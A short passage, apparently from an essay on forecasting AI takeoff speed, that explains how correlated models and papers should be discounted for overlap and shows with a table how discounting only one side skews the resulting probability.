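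Overlap among the models isn't evidence for a *slow* takeoff. Someone who started at 50% and moved to 99.6% by treating eight models as independent should drop to about 74% on learning how much the models share. The drop corrects the earlier mistake and still leaves them above 50%. To go below 50%, they would need a reason to think takeoff will be slow, such as evidence that research requires large experiments.

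It is also tempting to discount only the side you disagree with. Suppose eight models predict a fast takeoff with a ratio of 2 each, and four sceptical papers point the other way just as strongly. Both groups have an internal correlation of 0.6, and for simplicity their errors are unrelated to each other's. Starting from even odds, you get:

| Which side you discount for overlap | Probability of the claim |
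| --- | --- |
| Both | 52% |
| Only the models predicting a fast takeoff | 15% |
| Only the sceptical papers | 99% |

The evidence is the same in every row. The sceptics' overlap is easier to miss because they have written fewer papers in this debate than the modelers.
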